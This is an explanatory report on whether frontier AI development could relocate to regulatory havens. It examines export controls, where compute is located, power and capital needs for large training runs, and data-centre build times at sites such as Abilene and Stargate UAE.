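# Can frontier AI development move across borders? Chips, power, people and the prospect of regulatory havens

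## What does it mean for frontier AI development to move abroad?

A regulatory haven is a jurisdiction that attracts an activity by regulating it less than others do. Shipowners register vessels in Panama or Liberia partly for this reason, and companies book profits in low-tax islands. If some states forbid or burden the development of the most advanced AI systems, the work might likewise move to a small state that does neither. A strict state may then lose the industry and still face its products, which arrive over the internet. If the work cannot move, the few governments that control the necessary inputs can set terms for everyone else.

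### Basic terms

A frontier model is one whose abilities are at or near the best in existence, and a frontier developer is a company that makes them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The standard rises every few months, so a state that reproduces the leading model of two years ago has a useful and perhaps dangerous model, but not a frontier one.

Developers train and run these models on accelerators, which are chips designed for AI arithmetic. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best known. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power, or "compute".

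Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Post-training then shapes the model's skills and behaviour through fine-tuning on chosen examples or reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Both stages adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, which is called inference. Copies of a model can run at many sites, but developers have usually concentrated a large training run in one data centre because communication between distant chips is slower.

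### Who has a legal hold on the work

A government that wants to control AI development needs legal authority over something connected with it. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, name three such connections: the United States has jurisdiction over leading developers, the European Union over a market in which they want to sell, and any state over machines on its own soil. The origin of the chips adds a fourth, because the US Export Administration Regulations apply to accelerators after they have left the country and to foreign-made chips that depend on US technology.

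These powers often belong to different states. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) drew on public reports of 775 existing or planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. US companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, which accounted for 48 per cent of total investment. International law allows a state to claim authority over its nationals and companies abroad, so Washington may have a claim on a data centre in a permissive state through the firm that runs it. The 48 per cent is a rough estimate, because the study used investment as a proxy for computing power and found no operator for projects worth 36 per cent of total investment. Richardson and colleagues also note that a legal claim does not guarantee control, which depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements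 between governments.

### Four kinds of movement

Talk of AI development "moving abroad" runs together at least four different events, and a strict state's position differs in each.

An established developer might move its headquarters and staff abroad, along with its legal seat, code and weights. It could keep renting the same US data centres, but those would remain subject to US law, so a company trying to escape US rules on training would also have to find computing power elsewhere. Its old home state would lose its authority over the firm, but would keep some authority over the citizens who left with it and whatever power it has over chips and sales. A company might make such a move because it fears regulation, or because it fears expropriation if a government seems likely to nationalise the most capable systems.

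A company can also stay where it is and compute abroad. If it builds a data centre there, chips have to cross a border. If it rents one, an arrangement lawyers call remote access, it sends data and code over a network and gets trained weights back, without moving chips or employees. Chinese companies are the best-known case. US rules barred them from buying the most advanced accelerators, but they could apparently rent time on the same chips in neighbouring countries, where new data centres served that demand, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers export controls, had advised that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing capacity.

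BIS has since reversed its position. Since 19 November 2026, it has required a licence for advanced chips bound for a data centre anywhere that supplies more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China and certain other countries. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if a data centre later uses them to supply that much computing power to such companies, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

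The Chinese case is an imperfect model for a haven, though, because those firms were getting around a foreign government's control on chips and remained under their own government's authority throughout. A US developer that trained a model in the Gulf to avoid a US law would still be a US company. It would escape a law about data centres on US territory, but would still be bound by a law about what US companies may train.

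The third possibility is that a new developer starts in the permissive state. The host, rather than a stricter government, is then the firm's home state and has authority over both the company and its machines. This comes closest to a full haven, but it is also the hardest for the host, because accelerators, capital and experienced researchers must all come from abroad. Only published methods are easy to obtain. Foreign governments can still block the supply of chips and close their markets to the finished product.

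Finally, the weights of a finished model are a file, so they can travel without the company, the staff or the chips. A developer may publish them, which makes the model "open-weight", or a thief may copy them. The law does little to prevent this. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November 2026 rule removed a US export control on the weights of advanced models. The government had already said that it would not enforce the regulation containing that control. The state where the weights arrive has authority over the chips that run them, and other states can regulate sales to their own residents. But only the result of development has moved. The new holder can run the model and train it further, while its makers may be working on a better one elsewhere.

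### Footloose code or heavy industry

On one of two competing views, AI development moves easily between countries, and states with strict rules only push it elsewhere. Data, algorithms and trained models cost almost nothing to copy, and one person's copy takes nothing away from another's. Anyone with a network connection can use the machines. Experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed said that developers around the world could usually send training jobs to US data centres without a significant loss of performance. Distance matters much less for a training run than for a voice assistant, which has to reply at once. If a team in another country can train its model in Virginia, a team in California can presumably train one in another country. Supporters of this view can also point to South-East Asia, where data centres boomed after the US restricted sales to China. BIS (2026) gave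 circumvention through data centres in third countries as its reason for the new rule.

The opposing view treats frontier AI as a heavy industry with a single supply chain. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) grant that code and models are hard to control, so they focus on hardware. Outsiders can detect a large training run because it takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power. Chips are also physical objects, which can be counted and which suppliers can withhold. They come from very few firms: Nvidia leads in design, the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates manufacturing, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. A small state can quickly pass a permissive law, but it would still need to obtain the chips, data centres and power.

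The Washington think tank Brookings (2026) finds similar choke points in minerals, energy, networks and talent. It advises countries that want AI sovereignty to settle for "managed interdependence", meaning alliances that make dependence less risky. A haven would struggle to form such alliances if its only appeal was hosting work that its suppliers' governments had banned.

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Hardly anyone thinks that a chip factory can be moved at will or that a file can be kept at home forever. The dispute is about data centres full of accelerators, which are easier to move than factories but harder to move than files. South-East Asia offers evidence for both sides. Data centres there were built quickly where demand appeared, but they used US-designed chips that the US government had so far let suppliers ship there. The heavy-industry view will also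 hold only for a time, though how long is uncertain. Sastry and colleagues themselves say that better algorithms and hardware weaken controls on compute, as does the incentive those controls create to evade them or build a separate supply chain.

### The Oxford census

In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues at Oxford checked the websites and customer interfaces of six large cloud companies to find out where AI accelerators are located. Three of the companies were American (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three were Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent). These companies divide their services into cloud regions, each a cluster of linked data centres near a named city. For every region, the researchers recorded whether customers could rent any of five Nvidia GPUs relevant to AI. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, of which 101 regions in 30 countries offered at least one of these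 GPUs. China and the United States together had 49 of those 101 regions.

Countries differed more in the age of their chips than in their number of regions. The table shows some of the country counts from Lehdonvirta and colleagues.

| Country | Cloud regions | With any GPU | With the A100 (2020) | With the H100 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 22 | 18 | 8 |
| China | 36 | 27 | 9 | 0 |
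| Japan | 9 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Singapore | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Netherlands | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Switzerland | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Malaysia | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| United Arab Emirates | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| World | 187 | 101 | 48 | 9 |

Besides the two giants, 15 countries offered the A100 or H100, chips suited to training. The team called these countries the Compute North. Another 13, the Compute South, offered only the V100, a 2017 chip that is adequate for inference but slow for training. All other countries had no GPUs from these providers and formed the Compute Desert, which included most of the world's poor countries and some rich ones, such as Norway and Qatar.

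The map appears to support the heavy-industry view, but the explanations offered by the team's ten interviewees complicate it. Export controls explain why China has older chips, but not why other countries do. New chips may reach US sites first and spread later. Or providers may benefit from putting their best machines in a few large clusters, since customers can send work there from anywhere. If so, the machines are concentrated partly because the work is so mobile. The map would then show where cloud companies put accelerators when few customers had any reason to avoid US jurisdiction, which is weak evidence of where they would put them if many did. Being small evidently did not keep countries out of the Compute North, which includes Singapore, Ireland and the Netherlands.

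The Oxford team repeated the exercise in 2025 with three European providers added. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports 225 regions, 132 of them with accelerators, in 33 countries (The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* gives 32). Twenty-four countries had hardware fit for training. The United States hosted 26 of the 132 regions with accelerators, but US companies operated 87, according to The Decoder. At least 61 of those 87 were therefore in other countries, and a permissive state that hosts one of them is also hosting a US company.

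Neither count measures how many chips a region has, so a region with a few dozen A100s scores the same as one with tens of thousands. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has adopted the method and acknowledges this limit in *The geography of AI compute*. The OECD's current automated version, *AI compute*, sets a very low bar for frontier development because it rates a site as capable of training if it offers even one type of top-tier chip, and the A100 still qualifies.

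The larger gap for the question of havens is that the census leaves out private clusters and covers only public clouds, whose services anyone can rent. Meta trained its early Llama models on private clusters, and a developer in search of a haven might well build one. The census listed a single region with V100s for Malaysia in 2023, but National Law Review describes the country as regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips in these years. The United Arab Emirates had no GPUs in any of its three public cloud regions. Three years later, the US government considered the chips going there important enough to require a licence for them, except in deals among entities it had approved in advance.

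## What does a frontier training run need, and which countries have it?

Counting cloud regions shows where customers can rent chips, but a frontier run needs a very large number of chips working on one job. How many depends on the size of the run. Most public estimates of size come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the hardware and spending behind AI. In September 2026, it still listed the training of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP).

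### From operations to megawatts

An H100 can perform at most about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common number format for training. Real runs get much less out of the chips, which spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. Assume that the developer achieves 30 per cent of the theoretical speed (the "utilisation") and allows 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

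- Work per chip: 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.30 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.56 × 10²¹ FLOP
- Chips needed: 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 2.56 × 10²¹ ≈ 195,000

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* tracks a data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI's use. Epoch projected that its first stage would open in December 2026 with 253,000 H100-equivalents, 200 MW of IT power (the electricity that the computing equipment draws, excluding cooling) and a capital cost of $7.6 billion. At the same ratios, 195,000 H100-equivalents would need about 150 MW of IT power and $6 billion in capital.

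This calculation assumes that every chip works on the same run from start to finish, and that a smaller site costs proportionally less. It also assumes training in 16-bit arithmetic, whereas Epoch converts chips to H100-equivalents by their 8-bit speed. The result still holds if the chips in Abu Dhabi are, like the H100, twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit. A developer that trained entirely in 8-bit could need as few as half the chips.

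Epoch AI separately estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, compared with 468 million in the example. The lower figure equals about 102,500 chips running for 100 days. Both of Epoch's estimates can be right only if xAI either reached 57 per cent utilisation, which would be unusually high, or did part of the work in 8-bit precision. Epoch warns that its main evidence, xAI's public statements, is often vague.

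Older hardware would need more power. Epoch AI allows 700 watts for each H100 and about as much again for the equipment around it, so 195,000 actual H100s would draw roughly 280 MW. Epoch also estimates that Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents, 1.1 GW of capacity and a capital cost of $35 billion. At those ratios, the run would need about 300 MW and $10 billion in capital. A fair range for a run of Grok 4's size is therefore 80 to 300 MW and $3 billion to $10 billion, with a state that can get only older chips near the top.

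Renting computing power for a training run is far cheaper than building the site. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million, at a rental price of about $2 per H100-hour. Whoever builds the site pays billions and must keep the machines busy for years after the run ends, so a haven would need more business than one developer's occasional run.

### How fast the requirement grows

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. The table extends the example at that rate, using the ratios from Stargate UAE's first stage and then those from the full site, which will have more efficient chips. Epoch projects that the full site will have 2,021,000 H100-equivalents and 1 GW of power in early 2028, at a cost of $37.9 billion.

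| | FLOP | H100-equivalents | Power and cost, first-stage ratios | Power and cost, full-site ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 195,000 | 0.15 GW, $6 billion | 0.1 GW, $4 billion |
| One year later | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 975,000 | 0.8 GW, $29 billion | 0.5 GW, $18 billion |
| Two years later | 1.25 × 10²⁸ | 4.9 million | 4 GW, $147 billion | 2.4 GW, $91 billion |

The run two years later would need about 2.5 GW on the first-stage hardware if growth is fourfold a year, and about 5.5 GW if it is sixfold.

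The last two rows are extrapolations and do not describe actual models. There are no public estimates of training compute for the closed models of 2026, whose developers do not disclose it. Figures for earlier closed models are also uncertain. Epoch AI labels its estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 "speculative", and it inferred the compute of some older models from their benchmark scores.

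Fivefold growth may also be too fast for present conditions. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, or grown a little over threefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A developer can outpace both only temporarily, by giving one run a larger share of its machines or by training for longer.

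OpenAI has already broken the pattern of ever-larger training runs once, with GPT-5. Each main GPT model had been roughly 100 times larger than the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to keep up, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run instead used less compute than GPT-4.5's. OpenAI had found that more post-training on a smaller model worked better. Epoch expected the next flagship to be larger again, once OpenAI had learned how to scale up post-training.

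So a would-be host in late 2026 should probably plan for between a few hundred megawatts and a few gigawatts. A site with 1 GW of IT power is a reasonable yardstick because it could handle the run in the table's middle row on either set of chips, though it would not stay at the frontier for long if the old trend resumed.

### Everything besides the final run

Besides the final training run, a developer runs many smaller experiments, generates training data with existing models and trains some models that it never releases. It then has to serve the finished product to customers.

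The most detailed breakdown of compute spending covers OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI compiled it from press reports about investor documents and from its own estimates of individual training runs. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and about $2 billion on inference. The final training runs for the models it released cost only about $500 million. The totals are approximate because the investor documents dated from September and included projections for the last quarter.

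One company in one year might be an exception, so Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, also looked at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs accounted for 22.6 per cent of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 per cent at OpenAI. Their share of the computing operations performed is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending, because final runs use chips more efficiently than experiments do.

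Newer figures are less detailed but much larger. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
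| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's machines drew 1.9 GW, and in 2025 the company divided them about evenly between research and inference. The fleet had roughly nine times as many chips as the worked example and used roughly twelve times the power. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic appears to have split its 2025 spending similarly, with $4.1 billion for training and research and about $2.7 billion for inference, according to Epoch AI.

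Whether a haven has to host all of this depends on which rules the developer is trying to avoid. If a strict state limits only very large training runs, the experiments can stay and only the final run has to move. If it forbids the research, the experiments have to move too, and the haven needs about ten times the capacity that the final run alone would need. Inference is easier to place elsewhere, unless the strict state also bans the product.

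A new developer might get by with less. It could skip many failed experiments by copying methods that the leaders have already tested, or by training on their models' output. Denain and Wu looked for this effect and found only weak signs of it. MiniMax spent a larger share of its budget on final runs than OpenAI did, but Z.ai's share was only slightly larger, and estimates for three companies with wide error margins are weak evidence. A newcomer that saves money this way is also following the frontier, at least at first.

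### Electricity and capital

A 1 GW site draws about 1.2 GW once cooling and other losses are included, assuming the 20 per cent overhead that Epoch used for Grok 4. At full load, that is about 10.5 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. If the site averages three quarters of its peak, as Epoch assumes for training, it uses about 8 TWh. The table compares the full-load figure, and the $38 billion that Epoch projects for Stargate UAE, with national figures for five states that might host such a site. The national figures are approximate, for about 2023 or 2024, and show only the scale.

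| Country | Electricity use a year | The site's share | GDP | The site's cost against GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | 6.5 TWh | 160% | $90 billion | 40% |
| Iceland | 20 TWh | 50% | $33 billion | 115% |
| Paraguay | 20 TWh | 50% | $45 billion | 85% |
| United Arab Emirates | 160 TWh | 7% | $540 billion | 7% |
| Malaysia | 180 TWh | 6% | $420 billion | 9% |

Luxembourg already imports most of its power and would have to more than double its electricity supply to run a single gigawatt site. Iceland generates plenty for its size, but aluminium smelters use most of it. Paraguay owns half of the Itaipú dam on the Brazilian border and has long sold part of its share of the power to Brazil. It could in principle supply a gigawatt site by exporting less, though its surplus shrinks every year as domestic demand grows.

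National electricity consumption is an imperfect guide to which countries could power a training run. Bahrain, with about 1.6 million people, already supplies a 1.6 GW aluminium smelter, which Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* uses as a comparison for the largest data centres. A small country with its own fuel can build power stations for a single buyer, but it would be harder to do this every year. Epoch's article projects that training clusters will reach 10 GW by the end of the decade if trends continue. A cluster of that size would use more than half as much electricity in a year as the entire UAE does now.

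Few of these states would have to pay for the site. In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 probably owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Elsewhere, the developer or a cloud company may provide the capital. OpenAI and Anthropic already rent nearly all the hardware they use, though renting at that scale is expensive. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for a site in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents and part of a larger neighbouring site, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

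Foreign investors must also trust the host government. Once a data centre is built, the government can demand a larger share of the profits or even seize the machines. Silicon Continent, a newsletter on European economic policy, describes this risk as a common argument against putting data centres wherever they are cheapest. A haven that attracts firms by ignoring other countries' rules may have more trouble than most countries convincing lenders that it will keep its promises.

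Public wealth is one way around the problem, and the Gulf has by far the most. Abu Dhabi's sovereign funds hold well over $1 trillion, so a $38 billion site would take less than 4 per cent of their assets. Malaysia's main fund, Khazanah, has a few tens of billions, and the other three states have very small funds or none.

The announced price of a data centre may not cover the whole project. The Saudi developer DataVolt signed a $5 billion agreement for a 1.5 GW campus at Neom, which Epoch AI lists among planned sites. At Stargate UAE's cost per gigawatt, the campus would cost about $57 billion, so the $5 billion probably excludes the chips or covers only the first stage. In Epoch's 10 GW scenario, server racks cost $150 billion and the data centres that hold them cost about $90 billion. The host country's workers and suppliers can compete for part of the spending on data centres, but nearly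 all the spending on racks goes to imports.

### Heat and water

Almost all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so a data centre is cheaper to run in a cold country, but the saving is small compared with the cost of building it. If a site in a cold climate had an overhead of 10 per cent and one in the desert had 40 per cent, the desert site would need an extra 0.3 GW for each gigawatt of computing, or about 2.6 TWh a year. At 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, that would cost around $130 million a year. The capital cost is $38 billion, most of it for chips that lose their value within several years.

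How easily a data center can be cooled depends on the cooling method as well as the climate. The newest accelerators are packed so closely that air can no longer carry their heat away, so operators pump liquid through metal plates on the chips. This liquid can cool the chips even when it is quite warm, so outdoor radiators can remove its heat for much of the year without refrigeration. On the hottest days in the Gulf, the air is nearly as warm as the liquid, and operators have to run chillers or evaporate water.

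Evaporative cooling saves electricity but uses more water. For Grok 4, Epoch AI assumed that data centres consume an average of 1.8 litres of water per kilowatt-hour. Including the water used to generate the power, it estimated that the run used about 750 million litres. At the same rate, a 1 GW site at full load would use about 19 billion litres a year, or 50 million a day. A desert state would have to desalinate this water. Modern plants use about 4 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, so desalination would add less than 1 per cent to the site's electricity use. Closed cooling loops can cut water use sharply, but Epoch lists the cooling system at Stargate UAE as unknown.

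Climate therefore makes some countries a little cheaper than others as hosts but rules none out. The two hot countries in the table, the UAE and Malaysia, have attracted far more AI hardware than Iceland.

### Where the computing power is now

Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026). The remaining 18 per cent or so is in other countries. These are the newest national figures, and they are based on customs records and estimates of domestic production.

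The American share of new computing power is rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's data, puts it at 60 to 63 per cent in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. The newsletter also reports that China received 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but less than 10 per cent of the computing power, so counting chips can mislead.

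Older figures come from lists of known clusters instead of trade records. In May 2025, about three quarters of the capacity that Epoch AI had found was in the United States and 15 per cent was in China. Silicon Continent, working from Epoch's data, puts Europe at 4.8 per cent. The two methods measure different things, so the difference between China's 15 per cent and the newer 10 per cent does not prove that its share fell. Nearly all these numbers come from one organisation, so other publications that repeat them add little independent evidence.

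*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that national shares show where the chips are, but remote users may be elsewhere. The difference is large for China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese users have access to the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, about 1 million of them in foreign clouds, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. An earlier estimate, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, was about 2.8 million in total, though ChinaTalk considers that figure very unlikely to be precise. Even so, a million H100-equivalents outside China would be five times what the worked example needs. Data centres in third countries can evidently hold enough hardware for a 2025 frontier run, at least when a large foreign industry is paying for it.

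The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, counting chips sold but not yet installed. The five leading developers probably used less than half of the chips that were running. A haven would need about 1 per cent of the total stock for a run of Grok 4's size, but it would have to compete with other buyers for those chips. Epoch reported in May 2026 that rental prices had risen by about 30 per cent during the year as OpenAI and Anthropic bought up capacity.

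### Which input each country lacks

The Gulf monarchies can offer developers fuel, land and money, some of which are running short in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, says that grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition increasingly limit American construction. Electricity may therefore draw developers to the Gulf more than regulation does. Epoch's list of planned clusters includes a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, though most of it is years away. The Gulf states have no domestic source of advanced chips and few experienced researchers.

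Malaysia's grid is large enough for a gigawatt site, but the country lacks the public wealth to fill one with accelerators, so it depends on foreign companies to bring them. Paraguay and Iceland can offer clean and fairly cheap power, but a single site would cost about as much as their economies produce in a year. Luxembourg could better afford a site but lacks the power to run it. The Netherlands has the same problem, with a much larger economy but a congested grid. Silicon Continent reports that it has banned data centres that draw more than 70 MW in most of the country. Even the lowest estimate of the power needed for a run like Grok 4's exceeds that limit.

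Among the larger economies, France comes closest to having everything a frontier training run needs. Its government has promised 1 GW of nuclear power for the country's largest planned data centre, and one planned cluster would have about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. India and South Korea have plans on a similar or larger scale. None of the three is small, however, and France has to apply EU law, so it could not become a haven from European rules even if its government wanted to.

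Countries that lack one input might pool what they have. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's website, argues that no single mid-sized country can match Stargate, but that several together could share the fixed cost of training and then run the model separately. Silicon Continent's account of the EU's planned AI "gigafactories" gives a reason to doubt this. The EU spread them over many countries because each government wanted its own site and the EU budget is too small to compensate those without one. The five largest will each hold about 100,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half of what the worked example requires. A group of small havens would have the same dispute over sites, and no common budget with which to settle it.

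## How long does a gigawatt site take to build, and would outsiders see it?

Hardly any small state has a gigawatt site today, so a would-be haven would usually have to build one. Construction takes long enough for other governments to respond if they notice the work and understand its purpose.

### From bare ground to running chips

Builders clear the land, lay foundations, raise a steel frame and a roof, and then install cooling, electrical equipment, chips and network cables. The process usually takes 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study of two sites by the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research group. A large campus opens one building at a time, so chips may be running in the first building while crews are still roofing the last.

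The table draws on Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, the trade magazine Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center*, and histories, with dates, of sites that Epoch tracks.

| Stage | Typical duration |
|---|---|
| US grid connection of 200 MW or more | 4 to 5 years |
| Large transformers, from order to delivery | 2 to 4 years |
| New power plant | 2 to 3 years |
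| Clearing, foundations, steel and roof | about 1 year |
| Cooling, electrical work, racks and networking | about 5 months after the roof |
| Buying tens of thousands of chips | about 6 months |
| Installing 50,000 chips and bringing them into use | about 3 months |

These periods overlap, because developers can order chips while the building is going up and install them while it is being fitted out. Epoch AI assumes that fitting out takes 150 days, from a finished roof to first operation, or longer if cooling or power equipment is missing.

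Getting electricity is therefore the slowest step, at least in the United States. Electrical Contractor reports that utilities needed 12 to 18 months to supply a large data centre in 2022 and now need four years or more, because there are more requests and some are for gigawatts. Where they can, developers avoid the wait by finding land that already has a grid connection, or by installing their own gas turbines until the utility can supply them. Epoch AI regards on-site generation as a stopgap, since gigawatts of it would need a major gas pipeline. Once a developer has found power, the building and its equipment become the slowest part.

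A permissive state with its own utility could save years on the grid connection. In the UAE, state-backed companies plan power stations, transmission lines and much of the demand together. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) describes this coordination as harder for competitors to copy than the country's abundant energy. Two such companies, Taqa and Ewec, are building a 1 GW gas plant specifically to supply data centres. But a haven would still have to wait for transformers, because its government can't shorten foreign manufacturers' backlogs.

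### Memphis and Abilene

The cases below differ mostly in what was already on the site when work began. Build times are counted in months from the first visible work, except for the two Memphis sites, where they are counted from the start of the project.

| Site | Start | First capacity | Later capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis | 2024, in an empty factory | first system after 4 months | about 200,000 GPUs after 7 months |
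| Colossus 2, Memphis | early 2025 | 200 MW after 6 months | 946 MW by August 2026 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | May 2024, on open land | 103 MW after 16 months | 618 MW after 27 months |
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | June 2025, on open land | 200 MW after 18 months (projected) | 1 GW after 31 months (projected) |
| Ajman, UAE | by May 2024, on open land | first phase after 31 months (due) | |

xAI was quickest because it skipped several stages. It moved into a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, so it needed neither foundations nor a roof. The company has said that it built the first system in about 122 days and doubled it in roughly 92 more, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories*. An existing substation could supply only 8 MW, so xAI relied on gas turbines while the local utility built a larger one. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 turbines, although xAI had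 permits for only 15. Residents complained, xAI began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The photographs mattered because a local authority had power over the site and was willing to use it, which a haven's government might not be.

Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reported that xAI took six months to bring Colossus 2 to 200 MW, compared with about 15 months for similar sites, and suggested it could reach a gigawatt three months later. Reaching a gigawatt took far longer. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* still put the site at 946 MW in August 2026, though Epoch AI has since raised its estimate to 1,246 MW. xAI placed the site's gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval, which would make Mississippi a small regulatory haven for a power plant.

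Abilene is a better guide to what a haven would face, because the builders started from open land and its construction is unusually well documented. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, land clearing began on 31 May 2024 and the first building became fully operational around 26 September 2025. Oracle, which owns the chips, told investors on 10 September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW. Epoch estimates that the last two opened around 1 November, bringing the site to 824 MW of IT power. The developers still had a head start on electricity, because the first two buildings could run on a 200 MW substation from 2022. The site's main 1 GW substation did not look complete until July 2026.

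Forecasts for Abilene have slipped despite all this evidence. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that the site would reach 1 GW of total power, including cooling, in July 2026. Epoch now puts total power at about 147 MW a building, so the site passed 1 GW only with its seventh building, about four months late. The same article forecast that the largest American sites would take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW. Some projects also shrink. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* notes that OpenAI pulled out of a planned expansion at Abilene after work on the campus had begun.

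### Stargate UAE in late 2026

Epoch AI projects that the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi will open in December 2026, about 18 months after land clearing. The same capacity in Abilene, Texas, took almost 19 months. If that projection holds, the UAE, a small, rich state with no earlier site of this size, will have built about as fast as Texas.

There appears to be no public report that the 200 MW is running. Epoch updated its page about the site on 18 November 2026, but its newest satellite image is a year older and shows two partly built halls. The page lists current capacity as zero, and the December opening is a projection from that image.

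Later news comes mostly from people with a stake in the project. Early in 2026 the contractor ALEC said the structures were up and mechanical and electrical work was under way, according to Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate*. In May the UAE's ambassador in Washington said that a first batch of advanced chips had reached the country and that the 200 MW would come online "very soon", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). In August an executive at Khazna, the G42 company building the site, said it was still on track to hand over capacity that year. Workers had enclosed both buildings within about 12 months of the project's announcement, he said in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). In late October, The National found it unclear how far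 the first phase had progressed.

Khazna's record at its 100 MW site in Ajman is a reason for caution. In October 2024, Khazna announced that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. In April 2025, it said the steel structures were complete, but the Federation of American Scientists found that an image from that month showed unfinished foundations, and that the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna has moved the first phase to December 2026, more than a year after the original date. Epoch's projection for Stargate UAE relies on a comparison with Ajman. In November 2025, Stargate UAE's buildings in Abu Dhabi looked three to six months behind those at Ajman but were going up faster, so Epoch expected both sites to open at about the same time.

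The date for the full gigawatt, January 2028, is less certain. Epoch had seen no work beyond the first two buildings and assumed that eight more would start at intervals from December 2025. If each takes 18 months, the last had to start by about July 2026, and no public image shows that it did. Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target. In September, Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* cited unnamed officials and executives who expected the first gigawatt to continue with extra protection and the rest of the planned 5 GW campus to be spread over several locations. Each additional location would need its own grid connection, backup power and cooling. G42 said that work was progressing as planned.

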